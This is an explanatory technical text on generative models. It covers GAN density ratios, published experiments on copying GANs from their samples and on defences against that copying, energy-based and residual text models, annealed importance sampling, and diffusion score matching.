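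Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan write the density at x as an integral over every z whose output is at most x in every coordinate, differentiated once with respect to each coordinate of x. They say this is intractable for a deep network because nobody can work out which values of z belong in the integral, the integral often has no known solution even when the region is known, and the derivative has too many dimensions.

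GANs also tend to have far fewer inputs than outputs. Progressive GAN (PGGAN), a well-known design from 2018, turns 512 random numbers into the 12,288 values of a 64-by-64 colour image. Its possible outputs form a surface of at most 512 dimensions inside a space of 12,288. A generator that turns one random number z into the point (z, z²) is a smaller example. All its outputs lie on a curve, which has no area, so the density is zero everywhere off the curve and infinite on it. A real photograph will almost never lie exactly on PGGAN's surface, so its density under the model is zero however typical it looks. Someone with the weights can add a little noise to the outputs to make the density finite, then estimate it with annealed importance sampling, which is slow.

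### The density ratio in the discriminator

GAN training needs samples from the generator but not its density, because it uses a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish those samples from real images. The discriminator takes an image x and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data and not from the generator. Developers train the discriminator on a mixture of real and generated images, then adjust the generator so that the discriminator gives higher values to its outputs, and repeat. A discriminator, often called a critic in this setting, can also help train copies of text generators.

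Write p_data(x) for the density of the training data at x and p_G(x) for the density of the generator. If half the mixture is real, the usual training loss at x is proportional to

−p_data(x) log D(x) − p_G(x) log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_data(x)/D(x) = p_G(x)/(1 − D(x)). The best possible discriminator is therefore

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

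and rearranging gives the density ratio:

p_data(x) / p_G(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x))

If the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated images, an output of 0.8 means a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the image is four times as probable under the training data as under the generator. If it sees three real images for every generated one, this ratio has to be divided by three, giving 4/3.

The discriminator is a partial evaluator, because it gives the ratio of two densities without giving either one. A ratio of 4 is consistent with densities of 0.4 and 0.1, or of 0.004 and 0.001. If the generator matched its training data perfectly, the best discriminator would output 0.5 for every image, common or rare, and would reveal nothing about any image's probability. Hu and Pang note in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) that owners usually discard the discriminator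 before deployment, since only the generator makes new images.

A copyist can also train a new discriminator to estimate the original's density. The copyist takes a normalizing flow with a known density q(x) and trains the discriminator to tell the original's samples from the flow's. If D(x) is the discriminator's probability that x came from the original, multiplying q(x) by the ratio D(x)/(1 − D(x)) estimates the original's density, a correction that Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan also describe. For example, if the flow's density at x is 0.1 and the discriminator outputs 0.8, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the estimate is 0.4.

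This works best when the flow already resembles the original. When the two are easy to tell apart, the classifier's outputs are close to 0 or 1, and tiny errors in them can greatly change the estimated ratio. An output of 0.999 gives a ratio of 999, while 0.9999 gives 9,999. If the original is a GAN with fewer inputs than outputs, its true density is also infinite on the surface of possible outputs, so any finite estimate partly reflects the limits of the classifier.

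### How Fréchet Inception Distance works

Without densities, nobody can compute the KL divergence between a GAN and its copy directly. Hu and Pang measure the distance with FID, which needs only samples. One first passes both sets of images through Inception, a network trained to recognize objects, and keeps the 2,048 numbers it computes for each image just before its final answer. For each set, one then calculates the mean μ of these numbers and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance is

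FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single number per image, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Two sets with means 0 and 1 and standard deviations 2 and 1 have a distance of 1 + 1 = 2.

FID compares only means and covariances, so it can be zero for distributions that differ. For example, a fair coin that gives −1 or 1 has the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution. FID is also symmetric, so a high value does not distinguish a copy that omits some of the original's images from one that adds images the original would never produce. A low value is good evidence that two sets of images look alike overall, but not that their distributions are the same.

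### Copies trained on 50,000 samples

Hu and Pang trained four originals, using two designs, PGGAN and SNGAN, and two sets of photographs. PGGAN starts training at low resolution and adds detail in stages. SNGAN limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, and it produced worse images than PGGAN in these experiments. The photographs were 202,599 celebrity faces from CelebA and 126,277 churches from LSUN, all reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

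For each original, Hu and Pang drew 50,000 images and trained a new GAN on them as if they were real photographs. They assumed the copyist would not know the original's design, so they tried both designs for the copy. They measured the distance from the copy to the original, which they call "accuracy", and the distance from the copy to the original's training data, which they call "fidelity". Their later version, *Stealing Machine Learning Models* (Hu and Pang, 2021), published the same year, reports the same results with the two names swapped, so it is safer to describe the distances in full.

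| Original | Copy | Photographs | Original to training data | Copy to original | Copy to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | PGGAN | faces | 3.40 | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | faces | 3.40 | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| SNGAN | PGGAN | faces | 7.60 | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | faces | 7.60 | 5.34 | 17.32 |
| PGGAN | PGGAN | churches | 5.88 | 1.68 | 8.28 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | churches | 5.88 | 6.11 | 14.05 |
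| SNGAN | PGGAN | churches | 12.72 | 2.21 | 14.56 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | churches | 12.72 | 8.76 | 30.04 |

The best copy, a PGGAN trained on the outputs of a PGGAN face model, had an FID of 1.02 from its original. Hu and Pang call this a perfect extraction, which is too strong given what FID can miss, but the copy was much closer to the original than the original was to real faces. The copy was also trained on only a quarter as many images as the original. Hu and Pang did not train a PGGAN on 50,000 real faces for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much worse generated images are than real ones for training.

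The copyist does not need to know the original's design. In these runs, the quality of the copyist's own design mattered more than whether it matched the original's. PGGAN copies were closer than SNGAN copies in every case, even when the original was itself an SNGAN. For the SNGAN face model, an SNGAN copy had a distance of 5.34, while a PGGAN copy had a distance of 1.39.

The number of samples matters too. An SNGAN copy trained on only 10,000 images from the PGGAN face model had distances above 10 to both the original and the training data. Increasing the number of images from 50,000 to 90,000 reduced a PGGAN copy's distance to the training data only from 4.93 to 4.44. An exact copy would have the original's distance of 3.40, so more queries could bring only limited improvement.

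Hu and Pang estimated that queries were cheap, based on the price of a Google image-recognition service: $1.50 per thousand requests after the first thousand, which are free. At that rate, 10,000 images would cost $13.50 and 90,000 would cost $133.50. A provider of generated images might charge quite different prices, and the estimate leaves out the cost of training the copy.

### Why a copy enlarges the original's gaps

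A copyist who trains on the original model's outputs is training the copy to match that model's distribution, including its flaws. If the original's training photographs include people in unusual hats but the model rarely generates them, its samples will contain few such hats, and the copyist cannot tell from the samples that any are missing. The copy also trains on the original's faulty images as if they were genuine examples.

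Hu and Pang illustrate this with a GAN trained on points in the plane that fall into 25 tight clusters. Nearly all the real points lie within four standard deviations of a cluster's centre, but only 94.36% of the GAN's points did in a sample of 5,000, and 94.15% in a sample of 50,000. The other 6% or so were stray points, mostly of a kind that the training data almost never contained. A perfect copy of this GAN would produce the same stray points at the same rate.

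Copying also adds errors, which tend to resemble the original's. Hu and Pang sorted the face images into 30 groups with similar Inception features and compared how often each group occurred. The original PGGAN produced too many images from the common groups and too few from the rare ones, and its copies exaggerated both errors.

They summarized the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each of two distributions to an equal mixture of them. The divergence from the training photographs was 0.0041 for the original, 0.0091 for the PGGAN copy, and 0.0160 for an SNGAN copy.

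One likely reason is that GAN training puts only a limited penalty on leaving out parts of the data. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan explain that the original GAN loss is related to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whereas maximum likelihood minimizes forward KL. If the data are half A and half B, a generator that always produces A has an infinite forward KL but a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.31 bits. PGGAN and SNGAN use other losses, so this explanation does not apply to them exactly. If the original under-represents a rare kind of image, a copy trained in the same way can under-represent it further. A feature found in 1% of the photographs might appear in 0.6% of the original's outputs and, if the same proportion is lost again, in 0.36% of the copy's.

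The size of a sample also limits what it reveals. If the original produces some kind of image once in 100,000 draws, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 50,000 contains none.

The FID figures also suggest that the errors overlap. FID behaves like a squared distance, so two unrelated errors should roughly add up. For the PGGAN copy of the PGGAN face model, the sum would be 3.40 + 1.02 = 4.42, but the copy's measured distance to the training data was 4.93. The measured distance exceeds the sum for seven of the eight copies in the table, as expected if the copies partly repeat their originals' errors.

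### Adding real photographs or the discriminator

A copyist who has some of the original's training photographs can correct part of this. Hu and Pang first trained copies on 50,000 generated images, then continued training with real images added. The table gives the distance to the training data for copies of the PGGAN face model.

| Images used to train the copy | PGGAN copy | SNGAN copy |
|---|---|---|
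| 50,000 generated | 4.93 | 9.29 |
| 70,000 generated | 4.65 | 8.38 |
| 50,000 generated and about 20,000 real | 4.54 | 8.16 |
| 90,000 generated | 4.44 | 7.38 |
| 50,000 generated and about 40,000 real | 4.15 | 7.02 |
| 50,000 generated and about 61,000 real | 3.78 | 6.59 |

For the same total number of images, adding real photographs helped slightly more than adding queries. At about 90,000 images, the PGGAN copy's distance was 4.15 with added photographs and 4.44 with added queries. Real photographs helped a poor copy of a poor original much more. For an SNGAN copy of the SNGAN face model, adding a tenth of the training set reduced the distance from 17.32 to 11.04, and adding three tenths reduced it to 7.89, close to the original's 7.60.

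Hu and Pang also considered a copyist who has obtained the discriminator and can use its density ratios to select a set of the original's outputs that is closer to the training data. Their method, Metropolis–Hastings subsampling, keeps one current image and repeatedly compares it with a new one from the generator. The new image replaces the current one if its ratio is higher, and otherwise does so with a probability equal to the new ratio divided by the current one. For example, if the current image has D = 0.8, a ratio of 4, and the new one has D = 0.5, a ratio of 1, the replacement happens a quarter of the time. After many such steps, the copyist adds the current image to the copy's training set and starts the process again.

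With an exact discriminator and enough steps, the selected images would follow the distribution of the training data, provided the generator could produce every kind of image in it, because selection cannot add images that the generator never makes. The discriminators of PGGAN and SNGAN also output numbers that are not probabilities, so Hu and Pang had to calibrate them with a tenth of the real training photographs. The method also needs many more queries, because it does not use most of the images it considers to train the copy.

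The results were mixed. In the example with 25 clusters, selection raised the share of good points from 94.15% to 95.64%. For PGGAN copies of the PGGAN originals, the comparison of 30 image groups gave these Jensen–Shannon divergences from the training data, in thousandths:

| Copy trained on | Faces | Churches |
|---|---|---|
| the original's samples | 9.10 | 19.14 |
| selected samples | 8.17 | 19.89 |
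| ordinary samples and real photographs | 8.21 | 16.95 |
| selected samples and real photographs | 7.53 | 18.65 |

For faces, the discriminator helped about as much as real photographs did, and using both helped most. For churches, selecting samples with the discriminator made the copy slightly worse on this measure, and real photographs without selection gave the best result. Keeping the discriminator private denies a copyist something useful, but in these experiments the training photographs were at least as useful.

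### Using a copy as a starting point

A copy of a bedroom generator can save work on a different task, even though the copy makes only bedrooms. Hu and Pang copied a StyleGAN, then a leading design, that had been trained on about 3 million bedroom photographs at 256 by 256 pixels. They trained a PGGAN on 50,000 of its outputs, and this copy had a distance of 4.12 to the original and 6.97 to the real bedrooms. They then continued training the copy on other kinds of room and compared it with a PGGAN that started from random weights.

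| New photographs | FID starting from the copy | FID starting from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 kitchens | 7.59 | 8.83 |
| about 168,000 classrooms | 16.47 | 20.34 |

The copy was the better starting point in both cases, even when the copyist had plenty of photographs of the new kind. Hu and Pang did not compare it with a PGGAN first trained on photographs of real bedrooms, which are publicly available. The experiment therefore shows that the copy had learned something useful about rooms in general, but not that copying StyleGAN was the best way to learn it.

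### Perturbing the images

Hu and Pang see little an owner can do to stop a copyist from approaching the original's distribution, apart from limiting the number of queries. Their other defences aim to keep the copy away from the training data. Four of them alter each image before the customer receives it:

- adding random noise with a variance of 0.001
- adding noise calculated to make an image-recognition network classify every face as a goldfish
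- applying a slight blur
- compressing the image as a JPEG at quality 85

Two more defences change the random numbers that go into the generator. One returns images from nine points on the line between two of the customer's noise vectors. Vectors near the middle of that line are shorter than typical noise vectors. With 512 random numbers, the typical length is about 22.6, but the length at the midpoint is about 16. The generator therefore receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. The other defence returns 12 variants of each face, with changes such as a hat, a smile or glasses, so a copyist who collects 50,000 images gets only about 4,200 different faces.

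When the original was the PGGAN face model, all six defences increased the copy's distance to the training data for the same number of queries. Random noise and the face variants kept working as queries increased, while the other four became less effective. Hu and Pang acknowledge that a copyist might remove the random noise before training, but they did not test this.

It is also uncertain how much the defences harm honest customers. Hu and Pang checked the altered images with two automatic measures of quality and concluded that the defences did no harm. One measure gave 18.87 for the unaltered images and for all six defences, so it did not register any of the changes. On the other, where lower is better, adding random noise improved the score from 42.66 to 23.64. A measure that scores noisy images as much better than clean ones is weak evidence that customers would not mind the noise. Both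 measures also score one image at a time, so they cannot show whether a customer who wanted 12 different people received 12 versions of the same person.

### If the copyist can choose the noise

The copies in these experiments learned from images alone. If an interface also let users supply z, or returned the z behind each image, the copyist would have pairs (z, G(z)) and could train a copy Ĝ to give the same output for the same input, by minimizing

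Σ ‖Ĝ(zᵢ) − G(zᵢ)‖²

This is ordinary regression and needs no discriminator. It also brings back the simple test used for copies of classifiers, giving both models the same input and comparing the results.

Suppose the copyist knows that the original computes x = az, where z is a standard normal number and a is an unknown constant. One input-output pair is enough to find a. For example, if z = 1 and x = 2, then a = 2. With outputs alone, the copyist has to estimate the size of a from their spread, with a typical error of about 10% after 50 samples and 1% after 5,000. The sign of a remains unknown even then, because 2z and −2z have the same distribution. For a large network, the copyist would still need many pairs, but each would show what the copy should produce for a particular input.

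A copyist can't tell from samples alone which noise produced which image, since many different generators have the same output distribution. Any of those generators will do for a copyist who only wants similar images, which is why Hu and Pang's copies could work without pairs of noise and images. They also tested whether the distribution of the query noise mattered. The PGGAN face model was trained with normally distributed noise, but when they queried it with uniform noise between −1 and 1, the copy's distance to the original was 0.98, compared with 1.02 for normally distributed noise. The choice probably made so little difference because PGGAN rescales every noise vector to a fixed length before using it.

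The correspondence between noise and images does matter for some purposes. A customer who has saved the noise vector for a face cannot use it to recreate that face with a copy trained on samples. Some owners train a generator to produce a watermarked image in response to a special input. In *Ownership Infringement Detection for Generative Adversarial Networks against Model Stealing* (Hu and Pang), a watermark of this kind did not carry over to a copy trained on 50,000 ordinary samples.

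Many image services accept a seed, a short number from which the software generates the noise. The seed gives the copyist a usable pair only if they can reproduce that step, for example because the provider uses public software. Image-translation services, which might turn a photograph into a painting, provide pairs because the customer supplies the input image. *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* (2021) presents what it describes as the first model extraction attack on image-translation GANs.

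## Energy-based models and relative probabilities

An energy-based model can quickly compare the probabilities of two given outputs, but it has no direct way to produce an output. It is therefore harder to sample from than a GAN, a difference that can be missed because surveys list both as generative models.

### Energies and the partition function

An energy-based model is a function E, usually a neural network, that takes an output x and returns one number, its energy. Lower energy means higher probability:

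p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over every possible output, or an integral if the outputs are continuous. Suppose there are only three outputs:

| Output | Energy | exp(−energy) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | 0.665 |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.245 |
| C | 2 | 0.135 | 0.090 |
| Total | | Z = 1.503 | 1.000 |

Comparing A with B doesn't require Z, because it cancels: p(A)/p(B) = exp(1 − 0) = 2.72. If we add a fourth output with energy 0, Z rises to 2.503 and the probability of A falls to 0.40, but A is still 2.72 times as probable as B. The energies of A and B therefore give the ratio of their probabilities, but not whether either is common, which also depends on all the other outputs.

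For text or images, the sum Z has too many terms to compute. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, worked with 40-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,096, which gives Z about 10^188 terms.

Z also depends on the prompt if the model rates replies to prompts. A reply with energy 3 to one question may be more probable than a reply with energy 1 to another, so only the energies of replies to the same prompt are comparable.

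### Sampling with a Markov chain

The usual way to sample is with a Markov chain, a sequence of outputs in which each depends only on the one before. The Metropolis–Hastings rule, which Hu and Pang applied to a discriminator's density ratios, also works with energies. The sampler proposes a random change from x to x′ and accepts it with probability min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′))). This formula assumes that the reverse change is equally likely to be proposed. In the three-output example, the chain accepts 36.8% of proposed moves from A to B and every proposed move from B to A. Over a long run, 66.5% of its outputs are A, 24.5% are B and 9.0% are C.

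For images, random changes are inefficient, and Langevin dynamics uses the slope of the energy instead:

new x = x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) × noise

Here η is a small step size, the noise is standard normal, and −∇E is the score function. The score function moves x towards lower energy, while the noise stops it from settling at one output. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that the result is exact only as the step size shrinks to zero. If E(x) = x²/2, for example, the samples should have a variance of 1, but a step size of 0.1 gives 1.05 and 0.5 gives 1.33. Adding a Metropolis–Hastings test to each step removes the error.

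Langevin dynamics does not apply directly to text, because tokens are discrete. Gibbs sampling redraws one token at a time, given all the others, but it has to try every token in the vocabulary at each position. With Deng and colleagues' vocabulary, one pass through 40 tokens would take about 2 million evaluations of the energy.

These chains mostly move in small steps, so they can take a long time to travel between separate groups of probable outputs, called modes. Suppose three outputs lie in a row with energies 0, 10 and 0, and the chain proposes a step left or right with equal chance, staying put if there is no output on that side. Each end has a probability of almost exactly 1/2, but the chain accepts a move from an end to the middle only once in about 22,000 proposals, and it takes about 88,000 steps on average to get from one end to the other. If the middle output had energy 20, the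 crossing would take about 2 billion steps. A user who stops after 1,000 steps will probably have seen only one end, and nothing in those samples would show that the other exists.

Energy-based image models often sample with short chains. Bond-Taylor and colleagues describe models that take as few as 100 steps from random noise, and note that the resulting samples do not follow the model's density. Someone who copies such a system from its outputs therefore reproduces the short chain's distribution, not the one the energy defines.

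Another option is to train a generator q to do the sampling. Dai and Du describe how to fit it by minimizing the reverse KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = average energy of q's outputs − entropy of q + log Z

The entropy measures how varied the generator's outputs are. Training can ignore log Z, which does not depend on q, and needs no samples from p. But reverse KL penalizes missing modes only lightly, so the trained generator may leave some out.

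*Sampling from Energy distributions with Target Concrete Score Identity* (Kholkin, Vargas and Korotin, 2025) uses a different training method to learn samplers for Ising models from the unnormalised density alone. A Markov chain with the same number of steps did well on a 4-by-4 grid of variables, but became less accurate on a 10-by-10 grid and at lower temperatures, where neighbouring variables are more strongly linked. The learned samplers did better, although they also did worse as the grid grew and the temperature fell. The better of the paper's two new methods needs a number of energy evaluations proportional to the number of variables times the number of values each can take. That product is 200 for the larger grid, but about 2 million for Deng and colleagues' 40-token texts.

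### Annealed importance sampling

Absolute probabilities require an estimate of Z. The simplest method is to draw outputs from a distribution that is easy to sample and average the ratio of exp(−E(x)) to the probability of drawing x. This works when there are only three possible outputs. For images, nearly every draw contributes almost nothing, so the estimate depends on rare draws that may never occur.

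Annealed importance sampling replaces the single large jump with many small ones. It uses a sequence of unnormalised densities f₁, f₂, …, f_T, where f₁ is easy to sample and has a known total Z₁, and f_T is exp(−E(x)). Each run goes as follows:

1. Draw x from the first distribution and set a weight w to 1.
2. Multiply w by f₂(x)/f₁(x).
3. Move x with a Markov-chain step designed for f₂.
4. Repeat the last two steps for each later density, up to f_T.

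The average of Z₁ × w over many runs estimates Z. In the three-output example, let f₁(x) = 1, so Z₁ = 3, and use exp(−E(x)/2) as the only intermediate density. A run might draw C, which gives a weight of exp(−1) = 0.368, and then move to B, which multiplies the weight by exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The final weight is 0.223, so the estimate is 3 × 0.223 = 0.67. A run that starts and stays at A gives an estimate of 3. The average over all possible runs is exactly Z, which is about 1.503.

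But the logarithm of the estimate is too low on average. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, underestimating Z makes every output of an energy-based model look more probable than it is. The runs also depend on Markov chains, so they can miss modes. In *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, Guo, Tao and Chen (2025) identify high dimensions and multiple modes as the main difficulties, and say that guarantees on how much computation the method needs are still largely unexplored.

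### Likelihoods for GANs

The same method can estimate the density of an image under a GAN, once we add a little normal noise to the generator's outputs. The density is then an integral over all the random inputs z that could have led to the image:

p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz

The likelihood p(x) is the partition function of the unnormalised density p(z)p(x|z), with x fixed. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, estimated it by starting with values of z from the GAN's usual input distribution and gradually strengthening the requirement that G(z) resemble x. They used 16 runs per image, each with 10,000 distributions and 10 gradient steps per distribution, for a total of about 1.6 million gradient steps per image.

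They tested three kinds of generator on small images of handwritten digits, with 10 or 50 random inputs each. The generators were GANs, variational autoencoders (VAEs), which train a second network to guess z from an image, and generative moment matching networks (GMMNs), which are trained to match statistics of the data. The table gives average log-densities of test images in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The older kernel method draws a million samples and measures how close they come to the test image.

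| Model | Annealed estimate | Kernel estimate | Error bound on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 50 inputs | 991.4 | 351.2 | 1.5 |
| GAN, 50 inputs | 627.3 | 300.3 | 10.0 |
| GMMN, 50 inputs | 593.5 | 277.2 | 1.1 |
| VAE, 10 inputs | 705.4 | 408.7 | 0.8 |
| GAN, 10 inputs | 328.8 | 259.7 | 0.9 |
| GMMN, 10 inputs | 346.7 | 262.7 | 0.6 |

The last column comes from images that the models generated. Wu and colleagues knew the z behind each one, so they could run the procedure backwards from it and get an estimate that tends to be too high. The gap between the forward and backward estimates bounds the error. The z behind a real image is unknown, so this check is impossible for real images, and the errors there could be larger.

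The kernel method was off by hundreds of nats in some cases, and wrongly ranked the larger VAE below the smaller one. Looking at samples was no more reliable. Wu and colleagues couldn't see a difference in quality between the two GANs, although the GANs' log-densities differed by almost 300 nats. The larger GAN produced 37 ones and a single two in 100 samples, but this imbalance doesn't explain why its log-density was 364 nats below the VAE's, because even a tenfold error in a digit's frequency lowers the log-density by at most 2.3 nats. The GANs also failed to reproduce some individual training and test digits, which suggests they had missed finer variations in handwriting.

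These values depend on how much noise the researchers add, and that noise is not part of the GAN. The method needs the generator's weights, so a copyist with sample-only access cannot use it on the original. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) applies the method to newer designs and notes that the estimate is, on average, a lower bound on the true log-density, which becomes tighter with more intermediate distributions.

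### Residual energy-based models for text

Energy-based text models usually start from an ordinary language model, which makes sampling easier. Deng and colleagues define the probability of a continuation x as

p(x) = p_LM(x) exp(−E(x)) / Z

where p_LM is a fixed language model and E, the residual energy, corrects it. They train E as a classifier that separates human text from the language model's text. As with a GAN's discriminator, a perfect classifier would give the density ratio between the two. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) reports that classifiers could easily tell the two kinds of text apart, so there was something to correct.

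Suppose the language model gives three possible continuations these probabilities:

| Continuation | Language model | Residual energy | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.30 | −1 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.05 |

To generate text, Deng and colleagues draw 10,000 continuations from the language model, then pick one with probability proportional to exp(−E(x)). The second step doesn't use the language model's probabilities because they already determined how often each continuation was drawn. The procedure is exact only in the limit of infinitely many continuations.

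On news text, a 24-layer language model with 408 million parameters had a perplexity of 13.92. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. A residual model of about the same total size reached an estimated 12.4. Its perplexity has to be estimated because it depends on Z, but at the last token, where exact calculation is possible, the estimated and exact values agreed closely. In pairwise comparisons, human judges preferred residual models whose energy network reads in both directions to the plain language models for 56% to 60% of prompts.

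Deng and colleagues caution that the method needs a strong language model to start with. Reranking can't produce a good text that the language model never drafts.

### What autoregressive models cannot express

A language model's next-token probability depends on the total probability of every possible continuation. An energy function can score a complete text without computing that total, so it can represent some distributions that autoregressive models cannot.

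Suppose a valid text states a logical formula and then gives either the word "pass" or values for the variables that make the formula true. Checking a text is quick, so a small energy function can rule out all the invalid ones. An autoregressive model must compute, right after the formula, whether anything other than "pass" can follow. Doing that correctly for every formula requires determining whether a solution exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

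Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove that there are distributions of this kind that no compact autoregressive model can fit. Here "compact" means that the number of parameters grows only polynomially with the length of the text. The proof assumes that NP-complete problems have no efficient solution even with the help of a compact set of precomputed parameters, so more training doesn't help. Their comparison of model families shows what each gives up:

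| Family | Compact | Quick to evaluate | Quick to sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | yes | yes | yes |
| Energy-based | yes | yes, up to a constant | no |
| Autoregressive with hidden variables | yes | no | yes |
| Lookup table | no | yes | yes |

A language model that writes hidden reasoning before its answer belongs in the third row, so it can represent more distributions than a plain autoregressive model.

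Some distributions are easy to sample but hard to model autoregressively. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a program that picks two large random primes, multiplies them, and prints the product followed by the factors. An autoregressive model would have to factor the product to continue the text. If factoring is hard, every efficient autoregressive model has a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the program's output distribution once the numbers are long enough. Printing the factors first would remove this difficulty, because multiplying two known primes is easy.

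These results concern worst cases and long texts, and say little about how well an autoregressive model can imitate everyday writing.

### Copying from an energy function

Someone who obtains only an energy function can rank candidate outputs but needs extra computation to sample them. They can generate drafts with another model and rerank them by energy. If one in 10,000 of those drafts is a low-energy output, each good output takes about 10,000 drafts and as many energy evaluations.

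Sampling is harder still when the function can only be queried over a network. Langevin dynamics needs the slope of the energy, but an interface might return only the energy itself. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, estimating the slope by changing one number at a time takes 12,288 extra queries per step. The training method that Dai and Du describe can work with energy values alone, but its estimates are then much noisier.

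A rating may also preserve the order of outputs without being an energy. If a service halves the energies in the three-output example to 0, 0.5 and 1, the ranking stays the same, but the formula gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A copyist who doesn't know the scale can identify the best candidate but can't recover the original distribution.

Reranking also changes what a text system's reported probabilities mean. Suppose a language model gives reply A a probability of 0.9 and reply B 0.1, and the system draws several drafts and returns B whenever it appears. Customers receive B 19% of the time with two drafts and 65% of the time with ten, although the language model's probability for B is still 0.1.

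If the system instead picks among drafts at random according to their energies, the exact probability of a reply is an average over all the other drafts that could have appeared alongside it. Dai and Du call this intractable in general, though a lower bound is available.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, adding a quick yes-or-no filter to an efficient autoregressive model can produce a distribution that no efficient autoregressive model can copy exactly. Any efficient autoregressive copy would either allow some text that the filter blocks or rule out some text that it permits. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) likewise notes that imposing a condition on whole texts can be hard even when every next-token probability is quick to compute.

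Someone who copies a reranking system by training on its finished replies learns a different distribution from someone who matches the token probabilities of its underlying language model.

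## How diffusion models produce samples and probabilities

A diffusion model learns the score function of its training data at many levels of added noise. The score function does not depend on the partition function Z, because log Z is a constant and its gradient is zero. A network can therefore learn the score function without computing the huge sum that energy-based models require. The trained network can both generate images and estimate their densities. Each task takes many evaluations of the network, and the two calculations can disagree.

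### Adding noise

The noising process is fixed in advance. One common version turns an output x₀, such as an image stored as a list of numbers, into

x_t = e^(−t) x₀ + √(1 − e^(−2t)) z

where z is standard normal noise. At t = 0 the output is unchanged. By t = 3 only 5% of its amplitude remains, and the rest is noise. Write p_t for the distribution of x_t when x₀ comes from the data. Then p₀ is the data distribution, and for large t, p_t is close to a standard normal distribution whatever the data were.

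Suppose the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, written N(0, 4). Then p_t is also normal, with variance

v_t = 4e^(−2t) + 1 − e^(−2t) = 1 + 3e^(−2t)

which falls from 4 towards 1. The score function of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v is −x/v, so here it changes from −x/4 to almost −x.

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling Through Stochastic Differential Equations*, describe such processes with the equation

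dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

where f is a steady drift, g is the strength of the noise and dw is a tiny random step. The process above has f = −x and g² = 2. Other versions add noise without shrinking the image.

### The denoising loss

A network s(x, t) learns the score function from repeated rounds of the same exercise:

1. Draw a training example x₀, a time t and noise z.
2. Compute the noisy version x_t.
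3. Penalize the squared difference between s(x_t, t) and −z/√(1 − e^(−2t)).

The target in the last step is the score function of x_t for that particular x₀. Many combinations of image and noise can produce the same x_t, so the network can't predict each target exactly. Its best prediction is the average target over all those combinations, and that average equals the score function of p_t.

In the N(0, 4) example, when e^(−2t) = 1/2, the noisy value has variance 2.5, of which 2 comes from the data and 0.5 from the noise. If x_t = 1, the best guess is that 0.8 of it is data and 0.2 is noise. Dividing the noise part by its variance and changing the sign gives −0.2/0.5 = −0.4, which matches −x/v = −1/2.5.

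This training needs only samples, and it is close to maximum likelihood. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* that weighting the loss at each time t by g(t)² makes it, up to a constant, an upper bound on the forward KL divergence from the data to the sampler's distribution. A copyist who trains a diffusion model this way on another generator's outputs therefore reduces a bound on the forward KL from the original to the copy.

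### Running the process in reverse

To generate an output, the system starts from pure noise and runs time backwards from T to 0, following

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² s(x, t)] dt + g(t) dw

For the process above, a backward step of length h is

new x = x + h(x + 2s(x, t)) + √(2h) × noise

The reverse process resembles Langevin dynamics, except that its target distribution changes as the noise decreases. Langevin dynamics can get stuck in one mode, but at high noise levels the modes overlap, so the reverse process can distribute samples among them before they separate.

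Song and colleagues compared samplers on CIFAR-10 using one network, with one evaluation of the network per step:

| Sampler | Steps | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse process | 1,000 | 4.79 |
| Reverse process | 2,000 | 4.74 |
| Langevin dynamics at decreasing noise levels | 2,000 | 20.43 |
| Both, alternating | 1,000 of each | 3.60 |

Doubling the number of reverse steps barely helped, while spending the same computation on Langevin corrections helped considerably.

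### Accurate scores are enough for sampling

Two research groups proved in 2023 that a sampler works if its score estimates are accurate. Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning*, summarize the result, which makes two assumptions:

- At every noise level, the true score function is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving x by a distance r changes the score function by at most Lr.
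- At every noise level, the squared error of the estimate, averaged over draws from p_t, is at most ε².

The samples' distribution is then within a total variation distance of about ε from the data distribution, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of steps is polynomial in L, 1/ε and the dimension d, the number of values in an output.

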